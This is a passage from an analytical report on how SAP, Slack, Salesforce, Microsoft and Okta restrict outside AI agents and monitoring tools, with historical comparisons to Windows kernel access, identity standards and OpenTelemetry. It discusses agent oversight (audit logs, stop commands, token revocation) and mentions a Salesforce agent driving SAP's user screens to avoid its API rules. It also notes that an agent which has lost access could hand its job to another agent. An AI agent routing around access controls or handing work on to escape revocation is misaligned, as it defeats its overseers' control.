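Clause 2.2.2 also prohibits connecting the APIs to AI systems that "plan, select, or execute sequences of API calls" and copying data systematically or on a large scale. Both are allowed only through routes that SAP has endorsed for the purpose. SAP can slow, suspend or end the access of anyone who breaks these rules. Customers may not use proxies, gateways or custom code to get around the rules.

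Almost any agent plans and executes sequences of calls, so the clause would apply to the bank's finance agent even if it only looked up payments in SAP.

SAP has enforced the limit on copying at one interface, ODP-RFC. SAP built it for internal use, but other companies' tools used it to copy SAP data into data warehouses. On June 9 SAP released a security patch that blocks those tools. Customers can suspend the patch while they move to another method, but only until December 31, 2026, according to ASUG's *SAP API Policy Overview* (2026), a user group's account of an SAP webinar. In July ODP-RFC was still the only interface on SAP's prohibited list, though SAP expected to flag more.

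A manufacturer feeding SAP finance data into Microsoft's analytics service could use the opt-out, and ASUG reports that another documented route to the same data, ODP over OData, remains unrestricted. Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026) was therefore too pessimistic when it warned in May that such a manufacturer would lose the feed on June 9 and that both supported replacements ran through SAP's metered products. The manufacturer would still have to rebuild the feed. Koster's *SAP's Updated API Policy* (2026) lists the consequences for companies that relied on ODP-RFC, including reports that stop working and connectors that need replacing.

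### SAP's reasons and the objections

SAP says that agents load its systems in ways its older APIs were never built for. An agent that lacks context often works by trial and error, which multiplies its calls. Christof Momm, a lead software architect at SAP, told the webinar that in some products the company had to slow certain customers down so that they didn't degrade the service for others. He also pointed to attacks on the software that companies use to build AI systems, and to known weaknesses in MCP. SAP's slides also list "shadow agents", unregistered agents that can get past a company's usual defences.

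SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, gives a different kind of reason. In ERP Today's *SAP API Policy Raises New Questions About ERP Integration and AI Access*, he says SAP won't charge customers for access to their own data but will protect the know-how built into its software. The worry, according to an article SAP sponsored in VentureBeat, is that an agent following a sales order through delivery, billing and the ledger also takes in SAP's definitions of business objects and how they relate, which the company has refined over five decades.

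That may be fair to protect, but it is a commercial interest, unrelated to whether SAP's servers keep running. It resembles Farrell and Weiser's "potential competition" exception, in which an owner closes its platform because an add-on might make the platform easier to replace.

DSAG, the German-speaking SAP user group, accepts that SAP has legitimate security concerns. But in *New SAP API Policy* (2026), it objects that the restrictions seem to go beyond what is technically necessary. It also complains that customers can't tell which APIs the policy affects, whether SAP's online documentation forms part of their contracts, or what access might cost later. DSAG wants more time for the transition and a policy that itself protects existing integrations.

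CISPE, a trade body for European cloud providers, went further in *ECCO should scrutinise SAP* (2026), arguing that the restrictions could lock customers in, favour SAP's own cloud and AI products, and breach the EU's Data Act. CISPE said it would ask the European Cloud Competition Observatory, which it created, to examine the restrictions. Its members sell cloud services, so they would gain from easier access to SAP data. SAP's policy exempts any data export that the law requires.

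Forrester objects to SAP's strategy. It thinks SAP is closing its platform while it is weak in AI, and could have charged for its own agents on merit without banning competitors. SAP made its agent-building tool free until the end of 2026, but as of May it hadn't disclosed 2027 prices for the tool or for heavy traffic from outside agents.

A DSAG survey reported by Techzine (2026) supports the claim of weakness. In the survey, 3% of SAP customers used Joule, SAP's family of AI assistants and agents, in production. Among those already active in AI, 77% used Microsoft's Copilot. Thomas Saueressig, SAP's chief customer officer, disputes the survey because fewer than 100 organisations took part.

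If the survey is roughly right, SAP leads in business software but is a challenger in agents. We would then expect SAP to welcome Copilot, on the argument that a platform owner gains from good complements. SAP's restrictions fit lock-in better, as does a complaint from its partners, who told Techzine that SAP allows connections outward but restricts customers' own tools from connecting inward.

### Whether outside agents must go through Joule

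Forrester reported in May that other companies' agents could reach SAP data only through SAP's Joule agents. To query the general ledger, for example, a Microsoft agent would have to send its request to a Joule agent over the A2A protocol, and SAP would meter the traffic. Saueressig similarly told Techzine that agents could connect only by A2A through Joule.

However, SAP says in the FAQ section of its slides that customers can use any AI platform that connects through an endorsed architecture, using open protocols such as A2A and MCP. The policy itself doesn't mention Joule. Forrester also listed SAP's new MCP gateway as a supported route for agents. The gateway lets an outside agent call SAP's APIs as tools without going through a Joule agent.

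By the webinar on June 30, SAP was also allowing customers to connect agents through other companies' MCP servers, at their own risk, and it confirmed that its own gateway wasn't compulsory. SAP's architecture guide requires customers who do this to authenticate every connection, stay within SAP's rate limits and log every tool call. Each agent must also have a registered identity, so that SAP's records show which agent acted as well as which employee it acted for. The bank would want the same controls for its own oversight.

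Forrester's account matched what SAP's own executive was saying in May but was out of date by July. Part of it still matters because, as Techzine points out, an agent that bypasses Joule gets the data without the business context SAP has built around it. An agent that goes through Joule gets the context, but two AI models then interpret each request, which adds cost and makes the result less predictable. Using Joule also gives an investigator one more set of records to reconcile.

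SAP permits customers to use outside servers, but they must still follow its full API policy, including clause 2.2.2 of the general controls. A customer therefore complies only if the route described in the guide counts as an endorsed architecture. SAP's slides list it among the company's reference architectures, which suggests that it does. But even some of SAP's own MCP software does not qualify: the *Model Context Protocol Adapter* documentation warns that the adapter, which exposes a customer's custom services to agents, is not an endorsed architecture under the clause.

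One participant in the webinar raised the gap between SAP's strict policy and its more practical FAQ. SAP replied that the policy sets the legal framework and the FAQ explains how to comply with it. A bank's lawyers would still want the permission in the contract.

SAP now describes its approach as open. In October its technology chief, Philipp Herzig, said that its agent gateway gives outside agents "full interoperability" (Tredger, 2026, *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule*). Herzig added that customers can use SAP's agent hub to discover and document agents from other vendors, but the hub doesn't give a rival's console any authority over Joule agents.

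### Slack and Salesforce

Slack, the workplace messaging service that Salesforce owns, tightened its terms a year before SAP did. Its earlier terms already barred developers from using its APIs to replicate or compete with its service, and Slack could end their access without giving notice or a reason (Slack, 2022). The terms of May 29, 2025 added bans on exporting data in bulk through the APIs, keeping lasting copies or indexes of it, and using it to train large language models.

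Slack's new terms hurt Glean, which sells an AI search tool that works across a company's applications. The tool relied on Glean's own index of customers' Slack messages, and Glean told customers that the terms would limit how they could use their own data with it. Slack offered a replacement, the Real-Time Search API, which finds messages when a user asks a question but doesn't let the outside firm store them. In October 2025 Slack announced broader access to this API, along with an MCP server for agents.

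Slack had a reasonable security argument. Every lasting copy of a company's messages is another target for thieves, and a copy may stay readable to someone who has since lost access to the original channel. But Slack also sells its own AI search, and customers who trusted Glean could no longer choose to let it keep such copies.

Live search is good enough for an assistant that answers questions, but it is much less useful to an investigator. If the bank's service agent posted a confidential fraud note in a Slack channel and somebody deleted it an hour later, a search the next day wouldn't find the note, but an outside archive would still have it.

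Salesforce took a more open approach with its main product. In April 2026 it made data, workflows and actions available to outside agents through APIs and more than 60 new MCP tools, and Techzine contrasted this with SAP. On June 30 Salesforce (2026) issued mandatory rules for those agents. Agents may not disguise their identity, and developers may not use a chain of agents to hide which one started a request. Each agent should have its own credentials, and should take and keep only the data its function needs.

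Most of these rules would help the bank, especially the one on separate credentials. The clause on interfaces serves Salesforce's own interests more. Where Salesforce offers interfaces made for agents, outside agents "should use" them instead of its general APIs or other companies' products. This is milder than SAP's ban, but it moves agents onto interfaces that Salesforce could later meter or price separately.

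Salesforce has also tested SAP's restrictions. In a demonstration described in Monitor's *Bitka za uporabniško izkušnjo se seli na področje umetne inteligence* (2026), a Slovenian news report, a Salesforce agent entered suppliers into an SAP system by itself. Salesforce argued that this didn't break SAP's rules because the agent used the same screens as employees and made no direct API calls. Experts disagreed about whether it clearly breached the policy's spirit or was a grey area. Marro and Torr predicted this kind of workaround, and the dispute shows that it carries legal risk even when it works.

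### What the rules mean for monitoring

None of the three sets of rules bans a customer from exporting audit logs, the records of who did what on a system. All three vendors offer continuous export, though the price and contents vary.

| Platform | Outside agents that act | Continuous export of audit logs | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAP | Only through endorsed routes | Yes, through an API on its cloud platform | Basic logs come with the platform; the MCP gateway's records of agents' tool calls need a higher edition of its integration software |
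| Salesforce | Allowed, with a preference for its own agent interfaces | Yes, including live streams of some events | A paid add-on, commonly put at about 10% of what a customer spends on other licences |
| Slack | Allowed, but without bulk export or lasting copies | Yes, for events such as logins and file downloads, but not the text of messages | Comes only with enterprise plans |

Slack lets approved compliance tools archive messages through a separate interface on enterprise plans. Slack's ban on lasting copies therefore affects an AI search company more than a bank's compliance department, if the bank buys an enterprise plan and an approved tool.

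SAP's policy has no separate rule for monitoring tools. A tool that reads a published log API for its documented purpose should be allowed. But logs alone wouldn't show the bank that two payments answered one complaint. To detect that, a tool would have to keep copying payment records and compare them with the agents' requests, and SAP might treat the copying as systematic extraction. Forrester found no published limit on copying. A monitoring tool that uses AI to decide which records to check next would have a further problem, because it would itself be a system that plans sequences of API calls.

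Stopping an agent is even harder than watching one. SAP's policy and Salesforce's rules restrict what outside software may do, and neither gives an outside tool the right to pause the vendor's own agents. SAP's MCP gateway issues separate credentials to each outside agent, so a customer should be able to cut off one without cutting off the rest, but this control doesn't extend to SAP's own assistant, Joule.

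The lock-in explanation predicts that platforms will provide logs but no stop commands, as they do here. But a cautious engineer might make the same choice, because a faulty log reader does far less damage than a faulty stop command. The history of security software on Windows is a better guide to how much weight such caution deserves, because the argument there has gone on for two decades.

### Access to the Windows kernel

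The kernel is the core of an operating system and has full control of the computer. Security companies like to run part of their software there because it can monitor everything other programs do and is hard for attackers to switch off. But an error in the kernel can crash the whole machine.

Microsoft built PatchGuard into 64-bit Windows to stop other software from altering the kernel. Symantec and McAfee, then the leading security vendors, objected in 2006 as Microsoft prepared to release Windows Vista. Some of their products altered the kernel to intercept malicious programs. The two companies argued that criminals would find ways around PatchGuard while honest companies obeyed it, and they noted that Microsoft had just started selling security software of its own.

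Microsoft replied that such alterations made Windows unstable, that malicious programs used the same technique, and that its own products had to obey the same rule. Sophos, a competitor of Symantec and McAfee, said it could protect customers without altering the kernel. Under pressure from the European Commission, Microsoft agreed in October 2006 to build official interfaces for what the vendors needed. These arrived with Vista's first service pack in 2008, more than a year after Vista itself. Microsoft kept PatchGuard, but security companies could still run their own drivers in the kernel.

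In 2009, as it settled competition cases in Europe, Microsoft promised to document the Windows interfaces that its own security products used and to make them available to other security companies. The promise requires equal treatment but doesn't guarantee anyone the right to run in the kernel. If Microsoft moved its own products out of the kernel, it could ask its rivals to move theirs out too.

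Then, on July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights, and hospitals and banks lost their systems. CrowdStrike's software expected 20 inputs, but the update referred to a 21st, so the software tried to read memory that it shouldn't have. Because this happened in the kernel, it crashed Windows itself.

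A Microsoft spokesperson told the *Wall Street Journal* that the 2009 undertaking prevented the company from closing off Windows as Apple had closed off the Mac. The European Commission replied that Microsoft was free to choose its own business model within competition law and had never raised a security concern. The Commission had the stronger argument, because when Apple began moving security companies' software out of its kernel in 2019, it gave them an official interface for monitoring the system from outside the kernel. Microsoft could have offered something similar on equal terms.

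Microsoft has since required the security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually, so that a faulty update would reach only some computers before someone noticed. In June 2025 it announced a preview of a system that would let these companies' products work outside the kernel. It set no date for ending the products' kernel access, and at least one of the companies, ESET, had argued that such access should remain an option.

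### When a security reason is sound

The CrowdStrike outage shows that the danger platform owners describe is real. A reputable company with no bad intent did enormous damage through access it had used for years. Microsoft's case for PatchGuard was convincing because the danger came directly from the access it withdrew, and its own products were subject to the same rule. Those reasons don't apply to every restriction. The weak point in Microsoft's case was that rivals had to wait for a substitute, and a security product that works badly for a year can lose many of its customers.

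SAP's block on ODP-RFC is fairly easy to justify by comparison, because SAP never designed the interface for heavy outside use, a documented alternative existed, and customers had more than six months to switch.

The general rule on agents is harder to defend. SAP can control load by limiting the number of calls, whoever makes them, and it already does. Yet an agent that makes ten calls an hour needs an endorsed route, while a conventional program that makes thousands within its limits does not. The risk of mistakes is a good reason to restrict what agents can change. It is a weaker reason to restrict agents that only read data, since SAP's own guide links the risk of incorrect business transactions to agents that write data.

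SAP also decides which routes to endorse, and its own agents use the preferred one. It announced the restriction in April, before the substitutes were ready. Its MCP gateway only began to reach customers at the end of June, and ASUG reported in July that the dedicated gateway for the A2A route was not yet available.

Security is an even weaker reason to refuse an outside tool a feed of audit logs, because the tool doesn't run inside the platform and can't change anything there. Someone might steal the logs, but the customer can weigh that risk for itself, and the vendor can require encryption and short-lived credentials.

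A stop command deserves more caution. If an outside console mistakenly ordered every agent at hundreds of banks to pause, refunds and payments would stop at all of them at once, much as CrowdStrike's update took down its customers' computers. A platform owner could reasonably require testing, let each customer choose which agents the console may stop, and offer a pause that staff can reverse rather than deletion. But if the owner's own console could already send the same command, the owner would have trouble justifying a complete refusal on security grounds.

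## Evidence from identity management

Companies already use identity management systems to control access to hundreds of rival vendors' products. When an employee leaves a bank, one change in the system can close that person's access to email, the customer database and most of the other software the bank rents. The vendors of that software compete with one another, and some also compete with the company that sells the identity system, but their products still accept its commands. Identity management is therefore the market where vendors should be most likely to supply portable controls.

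### One place to grant and withdraw access

Single sign-on lets an employee open many applications after logging in once. *Barriers to Single Sign-On (SSO) Adoption for Small and Medium-Sized Businesses* (2024), a study by the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, describes the steps. When the employee opens an application, the application sends them to a central service, the identity provider, which checks their password and issues a digital ticket. The application confirms that the ticket is genuine and lets them in. The employer can therefore set one login policy for all its applications and keep one record of who signed in to what.

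Blocking someone at the identity provider prevents new logins, but it doesn't necessarily end open sessions or disable a password the employee created inside the application itself. Automated account removal closes this gap. When the personnel department records that someone has left, the identity provider sends each application a request to deactivate that person's account. Without it, somebody has to remember every account. CISA found that many small firms still keep track of accounts and passwords in spreadsheets.

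Both tools are portable across applications. If the bank replaces its customer database, it connects the new one to the same identity provider and keeps its existing rules. Replacing the identity provider is harder, because the bank must reconnect every application and enrol its employees again.

### Passport and the alliance against it

In 1999 Microsoft launched Passport, which let people use one account to log in to Microsoft's websites and those of other companies. By 2002 it had roughly 200 million accounts, largely because everyone who used Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, had one. But a shop that adopted Passport would depend on Microsoft to identify its customers. In September 2001 Sun Microsystems and about 30 other companies, including Nokia, Vodafone, General Motors and Bank of America, formed the Liberty Alliance to write an open alternative.

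Passport never spread far beyond Microsoft. The US Federal Trade Commission accused Microsoft of overstating how secure and private it was, and Microsoft settled in August 2002. The job site Monster dropped Passport in 2004, and eBay did the same in early 2005. Microsoft kept the system for its own services, and it became today's Microsoft account.

The Liberty Alliance didn't produce a popular login service either, but companies still use its work. In 2001 the standards body OASIS began developing SAML (Security Assertion Markup Language), a common format for login tickets, from drafts by small security firms. Version 2.0, which OASIS approved in March 2005, combined SAML with the alliance's specifications and a system that universities had built. Microsoft and IBM backed a competing standard, WS-Federation, and Microsoft's login server didn't fully support SAML 2.0 until 2010.

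Katz and Shapiro's model predicts roughly this split between Microsoft and its smaller rivals. The shared standard won among businesses, but Microsoft's customers waited about five years for it.

Later standards had Microsoft's support from the start. People from Microsoft, Google, Salesforce, Ping Identity and Nomura Research Institute wrote OpenID Connect, which appeared in February 2014 and does a similar job to SAML for newer web and mobile applications. By then Microsoft was selling cloud software to companies that also used Google's and Salesforce's, which may explain why it wanted logins to work everywhere.

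SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management) is the standard for creating and removing accounts. Salesforce, Google and several identity specialists began it around 2011, and the Internet Engineering Task Force published the current version in September 2015, ten years after SAML 2.0. Few application vendors adopted an earlier standard for the same job, which dated from 2003.

Vendors agreed on how to log users in long before they agreed on how to remove their accounts. They had less reason to hurry with removal, because easy logins bring a vendor more users, whereas easy removal can cost it money if it charges for each account. There is also a technical explanation, which is that applications describe their users in different ways, so an account is harder to standardise than a login ticket.

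### An independent supplier and a platform owner

Two former Salesforce executives founded Okta in 2009 to sell identity management for other companies' software. Okta is an independent supplier with no office suite or cloud platform of its own. It says more than 20,000 customers use its identity product (Okta, 2026). Its revenue in the quarter to October 31, 2026 was $834 million (Alspach, 2026), 12% higher than a year earlier. Added to Okta's results for the previous three quarters, this gives about $3.17 billion for the year.

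Its main rival is Microsoft's Entra ID, formerly Azure Active Directory. Microsoft said in January 2021 that more than 425 million people used it each month. It doesn't report Entra ID's revenue separately, but annual revenue from its whole security business passed $20 billion in January 2023. Market shares based on revenue would be misleading, because Microsoft includes a version of Entra ID with Microsoft 365 and many customers never pay for it separately.

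Bundling makes it hard for an independent supplier to compete. Suppose a bank has 5,000 employees on a Microsoft 365 plan that includes Entra ID, and a competing product costs $6 per employee per month. The competing product would add $360,000 a year to the bank's costs, so it would have to be worth that much more to the bank than Entra ID, even if it were cheaper to produce.

Microsoft also limits how far a competitor can replace its identity product. The Information reports that Microsoft doesn't allow Office 365 customers to replace Entra ID with a product such as Okta's. Companies can still have Okta check their employees and Entra ID accept the result, and Microsoft 365 is one of the applications that people most often open through Okta. But these companies use Okta in addition to Entra ID, which Microsoft's applications still require.

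Okta's growth suggests that many customers will pay for an independent identity provider even when a platform owner offers something similar at no extra charge. A company with software from dozens of vendors may prefer a provider that has no reason to favour one of them. But Okta's customers pay an average of at most about $158,000 a year, so most of its revenue probably comes from sizeable organisations.

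Competition hasn't always made identity products safer. ProPublica reported that a Microsoft engineer proposed a fix for a flaw that hackers later exploited in the SolarWinds attack on US government agencies and companies. The fix would have slowed logins, which managers found unacceptable while they were competing fiercely for identity customers. Microsoft has defended its decision. Customers would have noticed the delay but not the flaw, so competition rewarded the more convenient product, as Anderson's work on security markets would lead us to expect.

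Using an independent vendor doesn't remove the risk of concentrating control in one place, either. In 2023 attackers broke into Okta's customer support system and took files belonging to 134 customers. Some of the files contained data that attackers could use to impersonate logged-in users. CISA notes that security specialists responded by advising companies not to put their security tools behind single sign-on. Analysts still thought the benefits of single sign-on outweighed the risk.

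### Whether bundling is the problem

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is examining how Microsoft sells Entra ID. Fortune (2024) reported that a wider FTC investigation covered the product, and that competitors had complained about Microsoft's licensing and bundling. Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) reported in February that the agency had sent legal demands for information to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors. Some of the questions concerned Microsoft's bundling of identity, security and AI software with products such as Windows and Office. The FTC had made no final decision at that point, and it doesn't appear to have brought a case by early December.

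In October, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published its *Proposed decision* (2026), which would give Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software and let the CMA set rules for its conduct. The CMA must reach a final decision by February 13, 2027. The investigation covers Entra ID, according to the law firm Macfarlanes. *Shaping Competition in the Digital Age*, a response to the investigation, argues that the case should treat Microsoft's business products as a group because shared identity software ties them together technically as well as commercially.

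These inquiries lend weight to the lock-in explanation but don't prove it. Bundling also improves safety by giving single sign-on to companies that would never have bought it separately, and Bloomberg notes that a series of damaging hacks has put pressure on Microsoft to build more security into its core products. Forcing Microsoft to charge separately for Entra ID could leave some of those companies without single sign-on. Letting customers replace Entra ID with a competitor's product would avoid that problem, because those who wanted the included version could keep it.

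### The surcharge on single sign-on

Other software vendors face the opposite complaint, that they leave single sign-on out of their ordinary plans. An identity provider can't log an employee in to an application unless the application's vendor has switched on single sign-on, and many vendors do so only for customers on an expensive plan. Critics call the price difference the "SSO tax".

The website sso.tax lists vendors that charge more for plans with single sign-on, with prices recorded between 2018 and 2026. Across the 104 entries that give prices with and without it, the median increase is about 156%, and the price at least doubles in 74 of them. The increase is 25% for Zoom, 72% for Slack and 425% for GitHub. More than 40 other vendors don't publish a price for single sign-on. The site aims to shame vendors and leaves out those with small surcharges, so these figures don't represent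 the whole industry. Many of the prices are also several years old, and the more expensive plans include other features.

Minimum purchases can raise the cost further. Suppose a firm with 12 employees pays $10 per person per month, and the plan with single sign-on costs $20 per person with a 50-person minimum. Its bill would rise from $120 a month to $1,000.

CISA's study found that small firms faced several barriers to single sign-on besides cost. They often lacked staff who could set it up, their older systems didn't always support it, and even experienced users found vendors' instructions incomplete or wrong. Many customers didn't treat the problem as urgent until after a security incident. CISA relied on focus groups, interviews and earlier research, so the study doesn't show how common each barrier is. But it supports the weak-demand explanation, since cheaper plans alone wouldn't persuade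 a firm that sees no need for the control.

The surcharge looks like a way to charge richer customers more. Mitchell (2020), in *Site of Shame*, argues that businesses with revenue and employees need single sign-on while tiny firms mostly don't, so vendors use it to separate the two. To see why this is profitable, suppose an application has 1,000 users at small firms and 1,000 at large ones. Small firms value the application at $10 per user per month and single sign-on at another $1. Large firms value them at $12 and $15. Single sign-on costs the vendor $0.50 per user, and its other costs are zero.

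| What the vendor offers | Small firms pay per user | Large firms pay per user | Vendor's monthly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sign-on for everyone, at a price small firms will pay | $11 | $11 | $21,000 |
| Single sign-on for everyone, at a price only large firms will pay | Nothing, as they don't buy | $27 | $26,500 |
| A basic plan without it and an expensive plan with it | $10 | $25 | $34,500 |

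The vendor makes the most money by keeping single sign-on out of the basic plan, even though small firms value it at twice what it costs. If the vendor offered them the feature for an extra $1, large firms would buy that cheaper plan too. This is Farrell and Weiser's "price discrimination" exception, and it leads vendors to underprovide the control. The shortfall is worse if stolen passwords also harm the small firms' customers.

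Lock-in explains the surcharge poorly. A vendor trying to lock in its customers would gain most by withholding single sign-on from the largest ones, but those are the customers who get it. Small vendors also charge for it, though they have few customers to lock in. Single sign-on does not help customers move their data or working habits to a competitor, so withholding it does little to stop them from leaving. CISA also treats bundling as a pricing strategy that serves "to extract maximum consumer surplus", and recommends that vendors separate single sign-on from premium features and relax their minimum purchase requirements.

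Zeltser, in *Withholding Single Sign-On from SaaS Customers is Bad for Business and Security*, calls the practice understandable but misguided. He argues that wanting single sign-on is a weak sign of how much a customer will pay, and that a vendor that withholds it misses a chance to reduce its own security risk. Vendors might eventually learn this through competition, as Mitchell expects if competitors can make money by serving small firms well. But sso.tax added entries as recently as March 2026.

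An open standard specifies how products connect, but the vendor still decides who may use the connection and at what price. Vendors can therefore adopt the standard and still keep many customers from using the control.

### Giving agents a login

Okta now wants to manage agents' identities the way it manages employees', and Microsoft does this with Entra and Agent 365. Forrester's *Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack* (2026) describes Microsoft's registry of agents as a working product inside a proprietary identity system. The report found in the spring that no mature standard let an agent carry its identity, permissions and spending limits from one vendor's systems to another's. The US standards agency NIST had begun an initiative on agent standards, including identity, in February.

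Okta (2025) proposed an open protocol for part of this problem, Cross App Access, in June 2025. Suppose an employee signs in to an AI assistant through Okta, and the assistant needs information from the project-management service Asana. The steps are:

1. The assistant asks Okta for permission to reach Asana on the employee's behalf.
2. Okta checks the employer's policy and either refuses or issues a signed statement.
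3. The assistant gives the statement to Asana's login system, which returns a temporary access token.
4. The assistant uses the token to read or change whatever the employee's permissions allow.

The employee doesn't have to approve each connection, and the employer can set the rules in one place and keep a single record of the connections it has allowed. Okta says that when a company deactivates an employee's account, that person's agents also quickly lose their access. Automated account removal therefore works fairly well for assistants too.

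The protocol became an official extension of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and the MCP project declared it stable in 2026. The first identity provider it supported was Okta. By then Anthropic had added it to Claude, and Microsoft supported it in its code editor, Visual Studio Code. Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase accepted connections from agents that used it. By August Okta's ready-made integrations had grown to cover 14 companies, including Datadog, Notion and Slack. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* quotes a customer that had connected 2,000 employees through Okta.

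Adoption is still narrow. Orlando (2026) writes in *Archestra now supports Okta's Cross-App Access* that in March his company became the first of 110 MCP clients to support the extension. Amazon, Google, SAP and ServiceNow weren't on Okta's August list. Microsoft's support in a code editor doesn't mean that a company can replace Okta with Entra ID. An open protocol with one main identity provider could leave customers dependent on that provider. Okta took a step against this in May, when it opened its agent platform to rival identity providers (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

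Two products can follow the same standard and still fail to work together, because the standard leaves many choices open. In October 2024 the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, set up a working group to address this by agreeing on a stricter profile for business software. Okta, Microsoft and Ping Identity were among the group's early supporters. The profile, known as IPSIE, covers logging in, removing accounts and ending sessions. It mainly concerns employees' accounts, so agents should benefit most where they act for an employee.

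Okta splits its agent controls between two products. Agent SSO, which handles agents that support Cross App Access, comes free with Okta's main identity plans. Customers pay separately for Okta for AI Agents, which finds unregistered agents, covers those that don't support the protocol and includes a "kill switch". Okta has no agent platform, so it isn't charging extra to lock customers into one. The charge may reflect the cost of building harder features. But a company that gets the login at no extra cost still has to pay for the means of stopping the agent, much as small firms have to pay more for single sign-on.

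Demand for the paid product is growing from a low base. Alspach reports that Okta closed twice as many deals for the product in the quarter to October as in all earlier periods combined, although Okta's chief executive, Todd McKinnon, called it a "relatively small" part of the business.

### Why an agent is harder to control than an account

Identity management is good evidence that competition can produce portable controls. Companies that used many vendors wanted to manage access in one place. Smaller firms built shared standards when Microsoft promoted its own, and an independent supplier turned those standards into a large business. The process was slow and worked much better for large customers than for small ones. Microsoft's late support for SAML and its restrictions on replacing Entra ID fit the lock-in explanation, but the surcharge comes mainly from ordinary pricing.

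Application vendors also had a strong reason to cooperate with outside identity providers. Every successful login gives them a user, and they can let another company check passwords without letting it see or direct what the user does next. An agent platform gains in the same way when it accepts an identity verified by another company, but it gains much less from letting an outside console pause an agent, since a paused agent brings in no usage fees.

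A login is also a single event, but an agent keeps acting after it has permission. In the double refund, the finance agent would have had a valid identity for both payment calls, so even a perfect login system would have let both through. To catch the second one, the bank needed to check each payment against a record of what had already happened.

Revoking access can also take effect too slowly. Suppose the bank's ledger accepts an access token for ten minutes after issue, and a faulty agent sends six refunds a minute. If staff revoke the agent's access just after it receives a new token, it could still send 60 more refunds. Shorter-lived tokens would reduce the number. In September 2025, 20 years after SAML 2.0, the OpenID Foundation completed standards that let an identity provider notify an application of a change during a session. The application still has to support the standards and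 act on the message.

Cross App Access begins with an employee signing in, so it suits an assistant better than the bank's finance agent, which works with nobody logged in and takes requests from another agent. Okta's paid product also covers connections between agents, but Forrester found no common format for sending every platform a command from a control plane to suspend an agent or remove one of its tools. Without such a format, an agent that has lost its access can keep running and pass the job to another agent that still has access.

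## Evidence from observability

Observability is the collection and analysis of telemetry from running software. Since 2019, many rival observability companies have worked together on free software that produces telemetry in a common format, so a customer can send the same records to any of them, or to several at once. This makes observability a good test of how far competition can make a safety control portable.

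The term "observability" comes from control theory, where it measures how well someone can understand the inside of a system from its outputs alone (Sigelman and McLean, *A brief history of OpenTelemetry so far*, 2019).

### From a refund to an alert

Suppose the bank wants to know whenever its agents pay the same customer twice within an hour. Five layers of software have to work together:

1. Production. Code attached to each program records what the program does. Engineers call this code instrumentation.
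2. Transport. A program called a collector gathers the records, removes anything the bank doesn't want to keep and sends the rest on.
3. Storage. A database indexes the records and keeps them for a set time, such as 90 days.
4. Querying. Staff search the records and build dashboards from their searches.
5. Alerting. A rule repeats one search every minute and notifies someone if it finds two payments.

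A span is the record of one operation, and a trace is the set of spans that belong to one request. If platforms A, B and C all pass on the same trace number, the bank can follow the complaint from the chat to both payments.

### Why rivals shared the first layer

By 2019 two open-source projects were trying to standardise instrumentation. OpenTracing had joined the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a non-profit that hosts shared software, in 2016. OpenCensus came out of Google, which named Microsoft, Dynatrace, Omnition and Postmates as the project's other major investors (Google, 2019). Dynatrace (2025) says people informally called the rivalry the "Tracing Wars" and argues that competition between standards can lead to poor adoption and support.

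The projects merged in May 2019 to form OpenTelemetry. Its founding committees drew their members from Google, LightStep, Microsoft and Uber. Sigelman and McLean, one from each project, wrote that the industry needed to share the cost of instrumentation.

Suppose ten suppliers each need code to collect data from 500 common programs, at $20,000 per program. Each would spend $10 million working alone, or $1 million if they split the cost of one shared set. They would give up little revenue by sharing, because customers mainly pay them to analyse the data. A new supplier gains most, since it can serve customers without first writing code for 500 programs. A leader that has already written its own code saves only on maintenance and loses a barrier that kept new suppliers out.

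The collaboration has lasted. In 2025 the project's governance committee included employees of Datadog, Splunk, Grafana Labs and Honeycomb, which sell competing products. In May 2026 OpenTelemetry reached "graduated" status, the CNCF's highest maturity level, as Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* reported.

### Cloud providers and independent suppliers

Amazon, Microsoft and Google each sell monitoring tools with their clouds, but independent suppliers have built large businesses alongside them. Datadog's revenue was about $3.4 billion in 2025, and Dynatrace's was about $2 billion in the year to March 2026. Grafana Labs said in 2025 that its annual recurring revenue had passed $400 million. Cisco paid about $28 billion for Splunk in 2024. In its annual reports, Datadog names the three cloud providers' tools among its competitors, although it also rents computing from those providers. The cloud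 providers don't report their monitoring revenue separately, so we can't tell from these figures who leads the whole market.

The cloud providers had a reason to let these suppliers onto their platforms, because good monitoring encourages customers to rent more computing. Farrell and Weiser's argument about complements seems to hold here.

Amazon has even stopped developing its own instrumentation kits, which produce traces for its tracing service, X-Ray. AWS first announced that it would end support for the kits on February 25, 2027, but later softened the plan, according to a November 2025 entry in its *Document history*. The kits entered maintenance mode on February 25, 2026, and now receive only security fixes, but AWS lists no end date. AWS's *Migrating from X-Ray instrumentation to OpenTelemetry instrumentation* describes OpenTelemetry as widely adopted in the industry and as X-Ray's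 new primary standard.

Under Katz and Shapiro's model, we would expect a company as large as Amazon to resist this kind of compatibility. Customers who follow Amazon's advice will find it easier to send their traces elsewhere. But Amazon kept X-Ray itself, which stores and displays the traces, and it no longer has to write instrumentation for every new library on its own.

### Datadog and the route out

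Datadog made it easy to bring data in well before it made it easy to send data out. Radlein and Singh (2023), in *Datadog's commitment to OpenTelemetry and the open source community*, reported that Datadog's software could already receive traces and metrics in OpenTelemetry's format. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) did not report until June 2026 that the company's own software development kits (SDKs) could export traces to any OpenTelemetry collector. The gap of more than three years is consistent with a strategy of attracting customers and then making it hard for them to leave, but it may also reflect the work of changing SDKs for many programming languages. Customers could use OpenTelemetry's SDKs with Datadog in the meantime.

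People outside Datadog built a way for its customers to move to other tools. An outside contributor wrote a receiver that accepts data in Datadog's format and converts it to OpenTelemetry's. The contribution was closed before the OpenTelemetry project accepted it. An updated copy of the code appeared in August 2022, and pkg.go.dev's *Datadog APM Receiver* (2022) includes a note that the original came from a closed request.

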